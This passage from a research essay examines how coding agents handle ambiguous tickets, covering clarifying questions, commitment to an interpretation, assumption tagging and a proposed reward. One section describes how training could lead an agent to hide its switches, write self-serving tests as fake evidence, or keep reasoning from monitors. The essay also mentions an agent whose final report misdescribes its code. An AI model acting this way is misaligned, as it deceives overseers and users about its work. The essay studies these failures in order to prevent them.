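OpenAI's published guidance for its models is broadly similar to this rule. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in details itself while controlling real-world side effects. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, which thezvi summarizes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI also told models to state their assumptions.

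This guidance would plausibly let the agent write either version of the importer without asking, but require it to ask before running an overwriting import on a live database. It doesn't specify how sure the agent has to be. It also barely covers an agent that fills in the same detail differently at step 2 and step 4, since each choice on its own might be reasonable.

In practice, agents rarely ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested current harnesses on tasks that lack information only a person could supply. A task passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%, although both had a built-in tool for asking questions. In earlier tests with another harness, agents given all the information passed 80% to 90%. Some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent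 has moved from planning to implementation.

Stronger instructions helped, but unevenly. When Trinh and colleagues told Codex that it must ask and would otherwise fail, its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass rate rose to 53%. Claude Code responded more when they removed its permission to stay silent if it believed the codebase contained the answer. It then asked more questions, but its best pass rate was still only 15%. An importer agent with that permission might find an older function that overwrites records, take it as the answer, and not ask the user.

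These pass rates don't show how the same instructions would work on complete tickets, where any question wastes the user's time. An agent has to tell complete tickets from incomplete ones to know when to ask.

### Recognizing that information is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each issue with much of the detail removed, and ran agents in three settings:

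- **Full:** the agent receives the original issue and cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent receives the shortened issue and cannot ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent receives the shortened issue and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who has the original.

The simulated user answered only from the original issue and a list of the files that needed changes. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have that information.

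Interaction raised the share of issues that agents solved by up to 74% relative to the hidden setting. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The instructions required the agents to ask, so the experiment measures how much answers help an agent but doesn't test whether it asks when it needs to. The shortened issues also had fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague issues do, so the gain on real tickets may be smaller.

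In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask questions. They gave each agent either a full or a shortened issue, with instructions that encouraged questions to varying degrees, and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns.

| Model | Neutral: vague issues missed | Neutral: complete issues questioned | Strong encouragement: vague issues missed | Strong encouragement: complete issues questioned |
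|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging Llama to ask mostly made it ask more questions about everything. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Under the three-turn limit, some careful agents may count as silent because they read the code first and ask later. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the default results in *HiL-Dynamics* suggest that newer agents still often fail to ask.

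One possible cause is that a single model has to write the code and also notice what it doesn't know. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) instead uses one agent to edit the code and a second to look for missing information. On a vague version of SWE-bench Verified, this pair solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026), citing the study's June revision, reports that the agent solved 54.8% without any questions and 70.4% with the full issue. The pair therefore recovered 94% of the gap, and the single agent recovered 41%.

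The pair also mostly chose the right tasks to ask about. It asked nothing on 156 of the 500 tasks and solved 120 of them, while the agent that could not ask solved 121 of the same tasks. Judging from the figures, asking questions raised success on the other 344 from about 44% to 66%. With Kimi K2.6, the pair reached the same 69.4% overall, but it asked the user questions on 87% of tasks, nearly nine each time, compared with three for Claude.

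The comparison doesn't show why two agents did better than one, because adding the second agent both separates the jobs and gives the run an additional review. The advantage was smaller in a later test on short programming problems, where a reviewing agent raised the share of important questions that were asked from 19% to 24% but lowered the share of asked questions that were useful from 42% to 33%.

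### Training a model to ask fewer, better questions

An agent that knows something is missing still has to choose what to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model, CLARITI, to write the questions for a separate coding agent. Rewarding it for solved tasks would have required a complete agent run for every set of questions it tried, so they rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

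- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue does not already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that are not near-copies of other questions, including questions about other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the full issue, as a stand-in for what a user could know.
- **Relevance:** the average weight of the kinds of information requested.

The reward is the plain average,

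r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

A judging model scores the properties in this order. A set of questions that fails one stage gets no points for that stage and is not scored on later ones. The order matters because a question that the issue already answers is always answerable. Without the first check, the model asking the questions could score well by requesting information it had just read.

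The relevance weights come from an experiment with 700 vague issues, each missing some kinds of information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig fitted a model to predict the coding agent's success from the kinds of information present, then calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction. Error messages and similar details had a weight of 0.340, implementation details 0.184, and expected behaviour 0.105. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking is uncertain.

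They then compared the question-writers on 250 issues, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
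| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It solved three more issues than GPT-5, too few to be evidence that its questions led to better code. Without the answerability reward, the benefit almost disappeared. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's context. But GPT-5 nano's questions were about as answerable as that version's and led to clearly more solved tasks, so something else must have contributed.

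Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time, which reduces the expected benefit of asking. In the importer example with u at 80%, a question that always gets an answer saves 12 minutes. With a 37% chance of an answer, it saves about four and a half minutes on average, which is less than the time lost to the interruption.

The weights also don't suit the importer. "Should a repeated row replace the stored record?" is a question about expected behaviour, so it gets less than a third of the weight of a request for an error message. This makes sense for bug reports, where an error message helps the agent find the fault. But the importer produces no error message, and the agent already knows where the code is and needs to know what it should do.

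### Questions whose answers change the program

*ConTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects questions by their effect on the program's behaviour, without any training. A model first proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or already answered by the task description. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs written for the same answer produce it. The method keeps the question if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

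For the importer, the question about replacing stored records would pass this test. Given a second row for Ana Ruiz, programs written for one answer keep her old phone number, and programs written for the other store the new one. A question about whether to look up customers one at a time or all at once would fail, because every program would leave the same data. The test therefore removes questions about how to write the code, and it is almost the same test that separates two interpretations from two designs.

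This approach also has an advantage over waiting for sampled programs to disagree, because even a model that has settled on skipping has to write programs for both answers. It can still miss the ambiguity if the model never thinks of the question, or if a later step wrongly drops the question.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 vague programming problems and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions. On average across four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it asked 38% of the questions on the benchmark's reference list, while models that decided for themselves asked 19%. About 45% of its questions were on the list, compared with 42% of theirs. In a separate comparison with the small model Qwen3.8-27B, it found 21% of the listed questions, while Claude Code found 6%. Comparing the programs' outputs also removed some listed questions. Without that step, GPT-5-mini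 asked 39% of the listed questions rather than 35%, but 28% of its questions were on the list rather than 36%.

The effect on the code was much smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the vague problems with ConTRA and 62.5% without it. One reason may be that the method still missed most of the listed questions. Another may be that models often guess the answer the benchmark counts as correct, in which case asking changes nothing. That would also make these problems a poor test of cases like the importer ticket, where both guesses are reasonable.

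### When in the run to ask

An agent can ask the user too early or too late. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, partly because Claude read the code first and asked only what it couldn't find there. But if an agent starts editing before it asks, it may have to replace every edit that depends on a guess.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how delaying clarification affects success, without relying on agents to ask. They removed information from 84 tasks, then supplied it in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent typically needed with full instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks take 6 to 20 actions, and the coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro.

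| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Goal, coding | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input data, coding | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, coding | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

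Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. Let V(t) be the value of receiving the information at time t, and C(t) the share of actions so far that depended on it. Then

V(t) ≤ V(0) (1 − C(t)),

because the agent cannot take back what it has already done. This fits the tool-use tasks, where learning the goal late was worth nothing. It fits coding less well. An answer about the goal raised success by 0.40 when it came at 10% and still by 0.25 at 90%, presumably because an agent can rewrite code. In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues conclude that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all helped in their coding tasks. The coding rows rest on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the dip at 50% in the goal row amounts to three cases.

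On their own, agents did not ask for clarification early. In 300 sessions of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Longer projects give an agent a stronger reason to ask before coding. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. In one condition, the agent could inspect the materials and question a simulated client, but had to finish asking before it wrote any code. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of tasks when it asked first and 26% when it alternated. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39% and 13%, respectively.

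Li and colleagues suggest that answers arriving during the work kept changing the agent's understanding, so that it confused assumptions it had dropped with current requirements. This could lead an agent to switch between interpretations, and perhaps to oscillate. Both models also gave worse answers about the requirements afterwards when they had alternated between asking and working, which fits the explanation. But the agents may have asked fewer questions when they knew they could ask later, and Li and colleagues did not trace changes of interpretation through the runs.

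For the importer, this suggests that the agent should ask between steps 1 and 2. By then it has read the source and knows the code has no rule for repeated customers, but it has not yet written anything that depends on the answer.

### Users who are wrong, absent or forgotten

Simulated users make asking look easier than it is. They reply at once, answer any number of questions, and have a complete description of the task. The person who wrote the importer ticket, by contrast, may never have considered what should happen to Ana Ruiz's old number. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) addresses part of this problem with simulated users who miscommunicate or change their intentions without saying so.

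Even a simulated client that has the full requirements makes mistakes. Li and colleagues had a second model check each of 4,418 replies before the agent saw it, and at least 300 first drafts were wrong. A real user has no such checker, and an agent will probably hold to a wrong answer more firmly than to its own guess. Agents also misunderstand correct answers. After the client had fully explained a requirement, 2.8% to 6.4% of the agents' later answers about it were wrong, depending on the model. Agents also stop asking too soon, on average getting the client to fully disclose only a third to a half of the hidden requirements.

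During a long run, there may be nobody to ask. If the importer agent starts in the evening and the user returns eight hours later, waiting could waste far more time than a wrong guess. Meanwhile, the agent can write the code that recognizes an existing customer, which both interpretations need, and leave the choice open. If it has to choose, skipping is safer, because the files still hold the new numbers. It could also state its assumption in the final report instead of asking.

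Compaction can also lose the user's answer. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I keep the stored record or replace it?" and the user replies, "The first one." If compaction removes the question but keeps the reply, the agent can't tell what the user chose. A summary such as "clarified duplicate handling with user" omits the answer too. If the harness keeps a record of current requirements, it should store the answer there as a full sentence.

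A test can preserve the answer too. Fang and colleagues' plugin for Claude Code reviews an agent's choices after the agent has finished and writes tests that pass under the chosen behaviour and fail under an alternative. For the importer, such a test would import Ana Ruiz with a new phone number and check that the old one remains. If the test existed before step 5 of the log, it would fail when the agent made the CSV function overwrite. But a test that imports only CSV files would still pass after step 4, when the agent makes the JSON function overwrite.

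## Training agents to commit to an interpretation and report it

An agent has to choose an interpretation itself if nobody answers its question. It should then keep to that choice until it learns something relevant, and tell the user what it chose. Long before language models existed, philosophers and AI researchers studied when an agent should reopen a decision. Experiments with language models have examined telling them to commit, whether they follow their own plans, and having them label their assumptions. One training method also comes close to what fixing oscillation would require.

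### What it means to commit

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed that an agent's plans should limit what it still has to think about. Thinking takes time, during which the world can change, and an agent that weighed every option at every moment would never finish. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting still has to work out how to get there, but can ignore options that would make her miss it. Likewise, a coding agent that has decided its importer should skip repeated rows still has to work out how to recognize an existing customer, but no longer has to consider overwriting the existing record.

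In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists the conditions under which a discarded option is considered anyway. The agent then deliberates and may still keep its plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accordingly distinguishes reconsidering an intention (reopening the question) from revising it (reaching a different answer).

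Bratman and colleagues distinguish four situations that can arise when an option conflicts with the plan. The examples below apply them to an importer agent that has decided to skip.

| Does anything trigger the override? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent finds documentation that imported files hold the latest details, and changes to overwriting. |
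| Yes | No | It finds an old function that overwrites customers, considers whether this settles the matter, and keeps skipping. |
| No | No | It moves on to the JSON function and skips there too. |
| No | Yes | It reads the documentation but does not reopen the question, and keeps the wrong interpretation. |

The last row is lock-in. Oscillation doesn't fit in the table, which covers only cases where deliberation works properly and the same beliefs and goals lead to the same decision. In the invented log, the agent reopens the question at step 4 although nothing has triggered an override, then reaches a different answer from the same evidence.

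An override is only useful if it takes much less effort than the deliberation it controls. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough by some measure that the agent can check with almost no effort. A coding agent could easily check whether the user has sent a new message. Checking for new tool results would not be very selective, because nearly every step produces one. A more useful trigger might be a failing test that the agent did not write, or a document that mentions existing customers.

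### How often an agent should reconsider

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested commitment in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation in which an agent carries tiles across a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear. The paper compared, in several kinds of environments, bold agents, which complete a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The results showed that committing to existing goals was an effective strategy.

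Pollack, one of Tileworld's designers, reproduced this result in a richer version of the simulation in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at all 11 rates of change, although the difference was not significant at the slowest and the fastest. As the world sped up, its advantage grew and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is time to consider them. As the pace rises, the agent loses more by stopping to think. In a very fast world, the agent completes few of its tasks, so it also loses more with each opportunity it misses.

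A coding task is close to the slow end of this range, because the repository usually changes only when the agent edits it and the user's wishes rarely change between messages. Taken literally, Pollack's result suggests that commitment would make little difference there, but it could help a coding agent even if nothing around the agent changes. In Tileworld, reconsidering mainly wastes time. A language model that reconsiders the same evidence may also get a different answer and then replace working code, an effect Tileworld was not built to test.

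### Telling a model to commit

The simplest way to make a language model commit is to tell it to. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried this with Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, which answered 100 questions by searching for documents. After the third step, they added an instruction to choose a reasoning strategy, state it and follow it through. The instruction ended, "Do not change strategies or start over; build on what you have learned." A second group of runs received filler text of the same length, and a third received nothing. They ran each question ten times per condition.

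They measured how much the number of steps varied across the ten runs of a question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Text added after step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler. Part of that reduction may come from the filler itself, which seems to have made runs less regular. The reduction compared with the ordinary agent was 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy.

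The measure compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether any run changed direction less often. The results do illustrate the danger of commitment, since the four questions the agent consistently got wrong without the instruction were still consistently wrong with it. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt generally because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

They also looked for signs of settling inside the model. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were similar across runs, the runs tended to vary less in length, largely because they had retrieved similar documents. But average similarity was 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. Training a model to settle early, as judged by this signal, would therefore not steer it toward the right answer.

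### Committing to a plan before seeing everything

An agent can also commit to a plan based on assumptions it hasn't confirmed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent in text-based navigation and household tasks, using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The conservative agent planned only with facts it had been told or had observed. The aggressive agent filled in missing facts with assumptions, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned when the simulator rejected an action.

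Both kinds of agent solved similar numbers of tasks, but the conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts. In the navigation task, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had useful statistics about the layout, such as how often one room lay west of another. Without those statistics, they saved little. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reduction reflects better information as well as longer commitment.

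The models treated the statistics almost as facts, even though a room that is usually to the west is sometimes elsewhere. An importer agent could make the same mistake with a convention such as "imports usually update existing records", and it would take longer to find out. In the navigation task, an agent that assumes a nonexistent door gets an error message on its next move. But overwriting Ana Ruiz's phone number produces no error to prompt the importer agent to replan.

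An agent may also fail to follow a plan it has. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then passed it to an ordinary agent loop. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed if every step it could match occurred in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between.

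On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 25% of its plans, Qwen3.6-35B 24% and Gemma-4-26B 12%. Agents kept longer plans less often. Qwen kept 48% of its shortest plans, 22% of those with four or five steps, and 6% of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable under this rule, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. An agent may also have good reason to leave a plan once it has read the code.

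Oota and colleagues then replaced the ordinary loop with programs that enforced the kind of plan the model had chosen. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 36% to 44%. In the kind of plan that worked best there, a coordinating model divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers, so the division of labour may explain some of the gain.

An agent can also follow a plan's steps in order without keeping to one interpretation. Given the plan "fix the CSV function, then fix the JSON function", it can still skip existing customers in one function and overwrite them in the other. Assigning the functions to separate workers could make this more likely. To prevent a switch, the plan has to state the behaviour, for example "keep the stored record when a customer already exists, in both formats", and every worker has to receive that instruction.

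### Labelling what the agent assumed

Agents could also mark which parts of their work rest on assumptions, so that a person can check them. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in mechanical engineering in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*. Their agents received 50 written briefs to turn into specifications for a program that designs load-bearing parts. Forty briefs were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described problems that the agent should refuse. A script that contained the intended answers replied to any questions the agent asked. In some conditions, the agent also had to tag the source of each value, such as the brief or an assumption.

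The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol were as follows.

| What the agent could do | Right | Wrong, but delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume missing facts, no questions | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Assume and tag, no questions | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Tag, and ask only about assumed items | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| Ask freely, no tags | 50 | 0 | 59 |

Tagging alone did not improve the specifications. The drop from 44 to 42 is within the variation between repeated runs. In all eight wrong specifications, the agent had tagged at least one wrong detail as "assumed". But many correct specifications also had "assumed" tags, so a reviewer would have had to check 33 of the 47 delivered specifications to find the eight wrong ones, even ignoring tags on material properties, which the agent marked as assumed almost everywhere.

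When the agent was free to ask questions, 45 of its 59 questions were about complete briefs. Restricting it to questions about items it had tagged as assumed stopped this. But it still got three briefs wrong, and in each case it had tagged the faulty item as assumed without asking about it. Evidently, an agent can recognize an assumption and still not check it. Yang and Wang suggest requiring the agent, before it finishes, to resolve every assumption that would change the design, but they have not tested this.

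Claude Opus 5.5 also got 47 briefs right under the restricted condition, and it asked five questions. With material properties again excluded, it tagged assumptions in 7 of its 44 correct specifications, compared with 21 of 44 for GPT-6.1-Sol, so its tags would take less time to review. Two of its three errors were in items it had tagged as assumptions and not asked about. The third was a unit error in a value it had tagged as stated, so a reviewer who read only the assumptions would have missed it.

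One of the two researchers judged which of the disputed specifications were right, so the exact counts are uncertain. The finding that many tags were on correct work is more robust, and it applies directly to the importer. If a report lists forty assumptions, from the choice of a database library to the wording of a log message, readers could miss the one about Ana Ruiz's phone number.

### Training an agent to drop outdated values

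Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IACM-RL*, trained agents to keep track of a user's changing requests. In one example, a user asks for an alarm at 07:00 and then changes it to 06:30, and the agent has to set the new time without going back to the old one. The agents call software tools for tasks such as setting alarms, navigation and payments, but they do no programming.

Before each action, the model writes a short block of text that records the user's current goal, the values it has confirmed, its last tool call, any missing information and whether the user has just changed or interrupted something. When the user replaces a value, the old one stays in the block, marked as stale. StateForge instead deletes requirements that no longer apply. Keeping the old value with its mark could help an agent recognize it if it reappears elsewhere in the conversation.

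Zhu and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high reward. Their reward is

R = αR_belief + βR_action + γR_outcome + R_format,

where α, β and γ are weights.

- R_belief rewards tool calls that match the expected ones, and penalizes invented or outdated values.
- R_action penalizes repeated and invalid calls, and rewards asking for missing information.
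- R_outcome rewards completing chains of dependent calls and moving correctly to a new task after an interruption.
- R_format is a small penalty for malformed responses.

Two further training terms concern the block. One makes a block's wording more likely if the whole run went well. The other trains the model to act without the block as it would with it, so that it eventually tracks the user's wishes without writing anything down.

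The trained agent had the highest overall average of the methods that Zhu and colleagues compared on their own benchmark and two public ones. It also got into fewer loops and used fewer outdated values.

In all of these tasks, the user changes the requirements. The training teaches an agent to follow those changes, but the agent in the importer log needs to stop making its own. IACM-RL therefore does not train against oscillation, and neither does CLARITI, which rewards asking better questions.

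Parts of the method would also need to change for coding. A penalty for repeated calls would discourage an agent from rerunning its tests after an edit, when it needs a current result. Training the model to work without its written block might shorten its output, but would also remove a record that a user or monitor could check.

### A possible reward for keeping to an interpretation

The following reward is a proposal, and nobody has tried it:

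R = S − λU + μD.

S is 1 if the finished code behaves as the user wanted and 0 otherwise. U is the number of unexplained switches, which a model could count with the labelling procedure proposed earlier. D is 1 if the final report correctly describes how the code resolves the ambiguity, and 0 if it is wrong or too vague to check. The weights λ and μ set the size of the penalty and the credit.

Judging whether a switch is justified is difficult, so a simpler reward would penalize every switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent works on 100 tickets. Its first interpretation is right on 70, and on the other 30 it finds evidence of its mistake halfway through. Its code works 80% of the time if it holds the right interpretation from the start, and 50% of the time if it has to rewrite the code halfway. Code written for the wrong interpretation always fails.

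The table compares the average reward per ticket for three agents, excluding the credit for reporting. The first never switches interpretations. The second switches only when it finds evidence. The third does the same, but on 35 of the 70 tickets it first interpreted correctly, it also switches to the wrong interpretation and back for no reason. This leaves some mixed code, which lowers its success rate on those 35 tickets from 80% to 70%.

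| Agent | No penalty | 0.2 for every switch | 0.6 for every switch | 0.6 for unexplained switches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Switches on evidence | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Also oscillates | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.255 |

With a penalty of 0.6 for every switch, the agent that ignores evidence gets the highest reward, although it solves 15 fewer tickets than the agent that responds to evidence. Training would therefore push agents towards lock-in. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent that responds to evidence gets the highest reward in this example, because each justified switch raises the chance of success by 0.5. But if the evidence arrives so late that a rewrite would work only 10% of the time, ignoring it gets more reward even with a penalty of 0.2. Penalizing only unexplained switches avoids this trade-off, provided the switches are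 labelled correctly.

Labellers will sometimes mistake justified switches for unexplained ones. If this happens for a quarter of justified switches, a penalty of 0.6 lowers the reward for a justified switch by 0.15 on average, which is enough to discourage the late rewrite. The problem is worse if oscillation is rare, because most penalties would then be false alarms, as with the detector considered earlier. Training on deliberately ambiguous tickets, with compaction partway through, might make oscillation common enough for the penalty to be informative.

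Even a correctly labelled unexplained switch can be an improvement, because an agent may rethink and notice its own mistake. Let c be the share of such switches that go from the wrong interpretation to the right one. If changing to the right one raises the chance of success by 0.5 and changing to the wrong one lowers it by 0.5, the average gain from a switch is

0.5c − 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5(2c − 1).

At c = 0.5, rethinking is no better than chance, so penalizing it does no harm. At c = 0.8, the average gain is 0.3, so rethinking is still worthwhile under a penalty of 0.2, but a penalty of 0.6 suppresses it. Penalizing only returns to an earlier interpretation would not solve this, because an agent that had left the right interpretation by mistake would be penalized for going back to it. Before choosing λ, researchers would need to estimate c by reading runs where they know the intended behaviour.

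The credit for reporting is easier to check because a program can do it by running the code. The program imports a second row for Ana Ruiz from each file format, looks up her phone number after each import, and compares the results with the report. A report of only "Fixed the duplicates" gets no credit because it doesn't specify which phone number either import will produce.

With λ and μ both at 0.2, the agent in the importer log scores −0.4 if the user wanted skipping, because its code fails, it switched twice without reason, and its report is wrong about JSON files. An honest report of the mixed code would have raised this to −0.2. An agent that skips consistently and reports it scores 1.2 if the user wanted skipping and 0.2 if the user wanted overwriting. The credit makes an honestly reported mistake score higher than a misreported one, but much lower than a working importer.

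The credit should be fixed for the whole report. If each disclosed assumption earned 0.02, an agent could get 0.6 by listing thirty trivial ones, and its report would be as hard to review as GPT-6.1-Sol's tags. Restricting the check to choices that change an output, as *ConTRA* does for questions, would keep the report short.

### How training could hide switches instead of preventing them

A penalty for unexplained switches gives the agent a reason to supply explanations, whether or not they are good, and the agent can even produce its own evidence for them. Suppose an agent that is skipping customers starts to favour overwriting them. It writes a test that checks for Ana Ruiz's new phone number, and the test fails. A labeller might accept this new tool result as a reason to overwrite, but it isn't evidence of what the user wants, because the agent chose the expected number itself. The labeller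 therefore has to know where each test came from, and should not count a test as evidence for an interpretation that the agent wrote into it.

An agent could also avoid the penalty by leaving its interpretation out of its reasoning. If it writes an importer that skips for CSV, overwrites for JSON and skips for XML, and its reasoning shows both changes of mind, it loses 0.4 at a penalty of 0.2 per change. If it makes the same edits without comment, a labeller may assume the difference is intended, in which case the agent loses nothing. The user gets the same inconsistent importer either way, but the second run is harder to diagnose.

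Careless labelling would create the same incentive even for agents that do nothing wrong. If a labeller counted passing doubts as switches, it would penalize successful runs like some of Woolford and Suzuki's. Training would then favour agents that don't report their doubts, and users and monitors would lose some of their best warnings.

A safer design would base the reward only on the agent's stated interpretation, its edits and the behaviour of the code, leaving out its private reasoning. The agent would state its interpretation in a separate field before the first edit that depends on it, and update the field whenever the interpretation changes. Requiring the statement early prevents an agent from avoiding all penalties by declaring an interpretation only at the end. Agents in Wang's poker experiment nearly always acted on the decision they stated in such a field, but the experiment did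 not reward misleading entries. Here, an agent could leave the field unchanged while its code switched to another interpretation, so a program would have to test the code against the field throughout the run.

Researchers could then check whether the training worked by examining both the agent's reasoning and its finished programs. If the agent has become more consistent, its reasoning should contain fewer switches between interpretations, and fewer of its programs should treat the same case in two ways. If the switches disappear from the reasoning but the programs are as inconsistent as before, the agent has probably learned to hide them.

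### A sample disclosure for the importer

A useful report should say what the code does in the case that the ticket left open, why the agent chose that behaviour, and how the user can change it. It should also mention any change of interpretation along the way, because that tells a reviewer to look for leftover code. Suppose the agent in the log had noticed that the JSON function still overwrote customers and had corrected it before finishing. It could then have reported:

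> The importer no longer creates duplicate customers. If a customer in a CSV or JSON file already exists, it skips the incoming row and keeps the stored record. For example, if a file has a new phone number for Ana Ruiz, the database keeps her old one. The ticket didn't say which details to keep, and I kept the stored ones because overwriting could destroy information that exists nowhere else. If your files are meant to update existing customers, this is the wrong behaviour and both import functions need to change. Which did you intend? I treat two rows as the same customer if the full names match, so a different person with the same name would also be skipped. While working on the JSON import, I changed both functions to overwrite, then went back to skipping, with no new information either time. Both formats now pass a test that imports an existing customer with a new phone number and checks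 that the old number remains. I have not run the importer on your live database.
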